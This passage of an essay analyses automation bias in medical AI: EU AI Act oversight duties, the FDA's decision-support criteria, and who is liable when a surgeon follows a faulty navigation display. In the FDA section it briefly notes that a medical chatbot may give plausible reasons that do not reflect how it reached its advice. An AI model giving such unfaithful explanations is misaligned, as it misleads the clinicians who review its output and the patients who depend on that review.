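| Remain aware of automation bias | Notice that the screen has settled a doubt | Qazi's physicians had trained in judging AI output, and flawed advice still lowered their scores |
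| Interpret the output correctly | Know that an unmarked area may not be safe | Heat maps helped in one small experiment but not significantly in a larger one |
| Disregard or override the output | Operate by the visible anatomy | Choudhury's participants could reject any recommendation and accepted half of the wrong ones |
| Stop the system safely | Halt a robotic drill | A stop button helps only if someone sees a reason to press it |

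Article 14 gives the overseer abilities that she might not use. The surgeon in the sinus operation, for example, could have ignored the screen at any time.

Hospitals have their own duties as "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to take measures to ensure that staff follow the system's instructions for use, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

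Together, the two articles could make a landmark check compulsory. If the maker of an AI navigation system included the check in its instructions, the hospital would have to take measures to ensure that surgeons did it. This would probably protect patients better than the awareness duty, because an inspector can find out whether a surgeon touched a landmark but not whether she was thinking about automation bias. However, registration and tracking can work without AI, so the Act might not cover the system in the sinus case.

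Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on makers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The point about context is convincing, because a maker can warn a radiologist about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans she reads in an hour. The point about design is less clear-cut, since Article 14 requires suitable interfaces. The article's weakness is that it sets no standard for how well clinicians must perform when using them.

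*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. A standard could require clinicians to catch a set share of the errors planted in a test. If they caught 45 of 100 wrong outputs, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, and larger if only a few clinicians took the test. The test should also count how many correct outputs clinicians reject, because otherwise a system's maker could pass it by making users suspicious of everything.

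*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, overstates the case when it objects that there is no evidence that human oversight works. Küper's dermatologists usually kept their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and even Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists resisted some wrong suggestions. But how many errors people catch depends on the task, the person and the system, so a regulator cannot assume that a human reviewer makes a system safe.

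Article 14 sets a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely from features such as their face. At least two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent rule for a medical output that could lead a surgeon to remove healthy tissue. A similar rule for such outputs would work best if the second clinician had not seen the output.

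### A 2028 deadline that devices may escape

The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products were due to apply from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable shortly before the first duties for high-risk AI were due. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

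| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even after August 2028, many hospitals could use systems exempt from these duties. According to Cooley, a maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a navigation system in 2029 that was not designed to meet Article 14.

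The amendments also relaxed a general duty to make staff competent in using AI. Cooley reads the new text as mainly a call for governments to support training, while Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, thinks organisations must still take their own measures. On either reading, a hospital no longer has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Lewis Silkin notes that the stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

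Medical devices may leave this regime before the deadline. During the Omnibus negotiations, machinery got a full exemption from the direct application of the high-risk rules, with AI requirements to follow under machinery law. Devices got only a limited mechanism for removing duplicate requirements, according to Arnold & Porter's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026). MedTech Europe, which represents the industry, had wanted more and turned to a separate revision of the medical device rules.

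The European Commission had proposed that revision in December 2025. It would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly. The German Medical Association (2026) points out that neither Article 14 nor the hospital's duties under Article 26 would then apply to these devices. The Commission could later add AI requirements to device law through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. It would have to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements when doing so, but the association wants to replace that phrase because it would permit weaker requirements.

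On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed the general approach by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that members want to remove duplicate AI requirements and have the Commission propose rules suited to medical devices. They also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December and can then negotiate the final text with the Council, which represents the member states. The law still sets a 2028 date for devices, but Article 14 may never apply to them directly.

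The case for the change is reasonable, because device regulators already assess how surgeons use a product and what happens when it fails, and a second, overlapping assessment could delay useful systems without making them safer. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that nobody can guarantee when the new device rules would arrive or what they would cover, while AI already influences care. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, also warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

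The German Medical Association's most specific objection is that device law has no concept of a deployer, so moving the maker's duties into it would leave nobody with the hospital's duty to assign trained overseers. The committee's amendment seems intended to fill at least part of this gap. The association also asks that devices keep their present obligations until the replacements take effect, which would prevent a period with neither set of rules. This would add little to makers' burden if the Commission wrote the new rules on time.

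### The American test of independent review

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. Its federal device law instead uses the clinician's ability to check software as one test of whether the FDA regulates it at all. Under a 2016 statute, decision support is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA (2026) sets out in its guidance:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as heart monitors and laboratory instruments.
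2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It is intended to let the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Software that marks a mammogram and navigation software that processes a patient's scans both fail the first criterion, so they remain devices. A program that suggests an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions may fall outside FDA regulation.

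The fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends the software to make possible, so software can meet it even if a clinician never opens the explanation, or reads it and finds a wrong answer more convincing. The physicians in Chanda's study could inspect the sources behind each answer, yet they often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. The exemption therefore depends on a safeguard that often fails. However, clinicians also misread textbooks and guidelines, which the FDA does not review, and treating every program that contains medical advice as a device would burden many harmless tools.

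The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The National Law Review (2026) notes that the FDA made the first changes without seeking public comment. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options to meet the third criterion. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute. Such software still fails the third criterion, and the FDA could reconsider its enforcement policy without a new law. The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

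The evidence that a single recommendation causes more automation bias than a list is weak. In Spitzer's study, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came as a ranked list than when it came as a single diagnosis. The cases may have differed, but the result gives little reason to think that the old requirement protected patients.

The other main change is that the FDA now considers urgency under the fourth criterion, where it has also moved its discussion of automation bias. In 2022 it treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* (2026) links the two moves through the FDA's view that a clinician without time to consider other information is more likely to defer to the software. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke may therefore avoid enforcement, while software that predicts one within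 the next 24 hours remains a device.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only one article, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute. This criticism of the FDA's sourcing is fair, since the agency could have cited many experiments with clinicians. Those experiments support its general concern more than its emphasis on urgency. In Rosbach's study, pathologists abandoned correct answers equally often with and without a countdown. A better reason to regulate software used for urgent decisions is that clinicians have less chance to find and correct an error before it harms the patient.

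Covington also notes that the guidance does not mention AI or explain how a medical chatbot could meet the criteria. A chatbot may give reasons that read well but do not reflect how it reached its advice. A clinician who reviewed those reasons would then not be reviewing the basis of the recommendation. The FDA has not yet said whether such a product would qualify.

### Whether the surgeon was negligent

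Suppose the patient from the sinus operation sues. Her claim against the surgeon is for negligence. She must show that the surgeon owed her a duty of care, which is rarely in dispute, that the surgeon fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused her injury. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), describe that standard as the skill and care of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty under similar circumstances. (Hashimoto discloses that he is a consultant for Medtronic, which sells surgical navigation systems.)

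A surgeon who follows a wrong output is negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised the error, but not merely for following it. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool, and have held them liable for relying on mistaken guidelines or diagnostic software without checking critical information. The patient in this case has two good arguments: the tissue looked wrong for the position on the screen, and the surgeon went on without touching a landmark.

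Either side could cite surveys and experiments. Almost all the surgeons in the German survey said they tested navigation before a particularly critical step, so the patient can argue that a competent surgeon would have done so. The surgeon might reply that even very experienced clinicians, such as some of the radiologists in Dratsch's study, often follow wrong outputs. But a court can find a widespread practice careless, so evidence that an error is common does not settle whether it was reasonable. The surgeon's argument would be stronger if she had done the usual checks and still missed the fault.

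The patient must then prove causation, which in many legal systems means showing that the injury would probably not have happened if the surgeon had taken proper care. A three-millimetre error would probably have shown up at a well-chosen landmark, so she could succeed here. If the system had shown the tip correctly but put the planned target in the wrong place, a landmark test might have revealed nothing, in which case skipping it would not have caused the injury.

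A surgeon can also be negligent for rejecting good advice. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of one so sure of her first reading of the anatomy that she dismisses a correct warning and cuts the bile duct. As AI becomes a normal part of practice, doctors may have to justify ignoring it, just as they would now have to justify ignoring an abnormal blood test.

### Claims against the hospital and the maker

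A hospital may have to pay for its employees' negligence, and the patient can also sue it for its own failures. Hashimoto and colleagues say that hospitals need to vet an AI system before adopting it, confirm that it suits their patients, monitor its performance and install updates. A hospital that kept using the faulty TruDi curettes after the 2023 warning would have been hard to defend. In the sinus case, the patient would look for evidence that the hospital had not trained staff to repeat the registration after someone knocks the marker.

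| Defendant | What the patient must show | Difficulty in the sinus case |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Care below the professional standard, which caused the injury | Proving what the surgeon saw and whether a check would have revealed the error |
| Hospital | Negligence by its staff, or poor selection, training, maintenance or supervision | Connecting a general failing to this operation |
| Maker | A defective product or inadequate warning, which caused the injury | The system worked as designed until someone knocked the marker |

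Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that surgeons obtain certification for specific AI tools. They suggest that if a surgeon did not disclose being uncertified and the patient was harmed, a court could treat the omission as a failure of informed consent, even if the operation met the standard of care. Certification would give hospitals a clear rule to enforce, but Hashimoto and colleagues go too far in presenting it as an objective, yes-or-no confirmation of competence. Training alone did not protect the physicians in Qazi's study from automation bias, so certification should include a test in which some of the AI's outputs are wrong.

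In the United States, claims against makers can rest on defective design, inadequate testing or failure to warn. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive confirms that software is a product, whether it runs inside a device or on its own. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the previous rules. Under the directive, the patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

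The directive makes it easier for a patient to prove a defect and its causal link to the harm. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Access to the system's records may matter most to a patient who was under anaesthetic when the screen went wrong.

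The dispute over Article 14 affects liability because of the presumption about safety requirements. If the article applied to an AI navigation system and the maker had ignored it, the patient could argue that the court should presume a defect. If that part of the AI Act stops covering devices, her argument would depend on how precisely the Commission writes the replacement, because it would be much harder to show that a maker had breached a vague duty to consider oversight.

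If a product defect and a surgeon's mistake together injure a patient, such as a faulty display and an inadequate check, the surgeon's mistake would not reduce what the maker owes her. The maker might recover part of the money from the surgeon or hospital, but the patient would not have to wait for them to settle that. This rule would not help the patient in the original sinus case unless she could show that the product was defective because it lacked a proper warning or an alarm for a displaced marker.

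Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws implementing the directive. If a country is late, patients there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The directive leaves negligence claims against surgeons and hospitals to national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make some fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

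EU device law now requires makers to have enough financial cover for claims, and it makes the European representative of a foreign manufacturer jointly liable for defective devices in some circumstances. The German Medical Association objects that the Commission's revision would delete both rules. It cites the scandal over faulty PIP breast implants, in which compulsory insurance under French law paid patients in France but not those elsewhere. The association argues that if the EU makes approval easier, it should strengthen liability in return, and it proposes compulsory insurance. That seems right, because easier rules of proof do little for a patient if the company is insolvent.

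### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Very few courts have decided cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor choosing a drug dose with advice from an AI. They varied whether the AI recommended standard or unusual care and whether the doctor accepted its advice. The patient was harmed in every version.

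When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted the advice than if she rejected it. A doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care did not get similar protection, a result Hashimoto and colleagues also draw attention to. Jurors seem to give doctors credit both for providing standard care and for agreeing with the machine, so a doctor who did only one of these has no clear advantage over a doctor who did only the other.

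In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to judge a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or a cancer. For the brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had detected it, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Participants were less inclined to blame the radiologist for disagreeing with the AI when they were told how often the AI raised false alarms.

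These participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most claims never reach a jury, and European countries rarely use juries in civil cases. But lawyers and insurers have to predict what a jury would do when they settle a claim, so jurors' attitudes may still influence how doctors behave.

### How liability can encourage deference

The brain-bleed result applies to a situation radiologists face every day. Software flags a spot that a radiologist thinks is harmless. If she orders another scan and the spot is harmless, the patient has had an unnecessary test, but she is unlikely to be sued. If she dismisses the flag and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can show a jury the marked image. She therefore has a legal reason to defer to the software even when her own judgement is better.

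The pressure is weaker when both possible mistakes would injure the patient. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments and the AI recommends the one she thinks is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that she is right, and suppose that the wrong treatment always causes an injury. If the brain-bleed figures carried over, a claim would succeed 50% of the time if she had followed the AI and 73% if she had overridden it. Her chances of losing a claim would be:

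following the AI: p × 0.50

overriding the AI: (1 − p) × 0.73

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.59. If she is 55% sure of her own view, overriding the AI is better for the patient but following it is safer for her. If she is 80% sure, overriding it is better for both of them. On these assumptions, liability distorts only close decisions. The distortion could be greater in practice if doctors overestimate their legal risk, or if the hospital requires them to justify every override but doesn't require them to justify following the AI.

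Liability may also have the opposite effect and lead some doctors to ignore good advice or refuse to use AI at all, because courts can hold them liable for blindly following a tool. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in ordinary practice. A hospital could reduce both by asking doctors for a short reason whenever they disagree with the machine about an important decision, whichever answer they choose. It should also record the system's error rate, since Bernstein's experiment suggests that jurors treat a doctor's disagreement more fairly when they know that rate.

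### Whether the human is there to take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure that they had little power to control. The term compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the system and its maker. Critics of human oversight in medicine similarly complain that a company can sell software that works faster than anyone can check, state in the manual that a doctor must verify every output, and then blame the doctor when the software fails.

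Some features of current practice support the complaint. Hashimoto and colleagues note that suppliers may use contracts to disclaim liability or to make the hospital cover their losses. Surgeons tend to accept final responsibility as "captain of the ship". Patients and courts can easily identify the surgeon, but they may miss a software fault when only the maker can read the records that show it.

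The German Medical Association defends the doctor's role by arguing that physicians are responsible for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment and cannot delegate this responsibility, least of all to AI. A patient needs someone who knows her case, can explain what happened and had a duty to protect her. If responsibility were spread among a surgeon, a hospital, a software company and the suppliers of its data, each could blame the others and nobody would have much reason to prevent further injuries.

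That is a good reason to have someone answerable, but it doesn't show that the same person should bear all the blame or pay all the damages. The surgeon can owe the patient an honest account of the operation even if the display was defective and its maker pays the damages. Whether she also deserves blame should depend on what she could have done. In the sinus case, she had seen a warning sign and could have tested the screen in a few seconds, so it is fair to hold her partly responsible. It would be unfair to blame a surgeon who had tested the display properly and had no sign that it was wrong.

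The same reasoning applies to organisations. If a hospital gives a radiologist 30 seconds per scan and a patient is injured because the radiologist did not check an output, the hospital should not be able to cite a policy requiring checks as a defence. A maker that relies on clinicians to catch its system's errors should have to show that clinicians like its intended users can catch them in the time they will have, because without that evidence, clinician review mostly affects whom an injured patient sues first.
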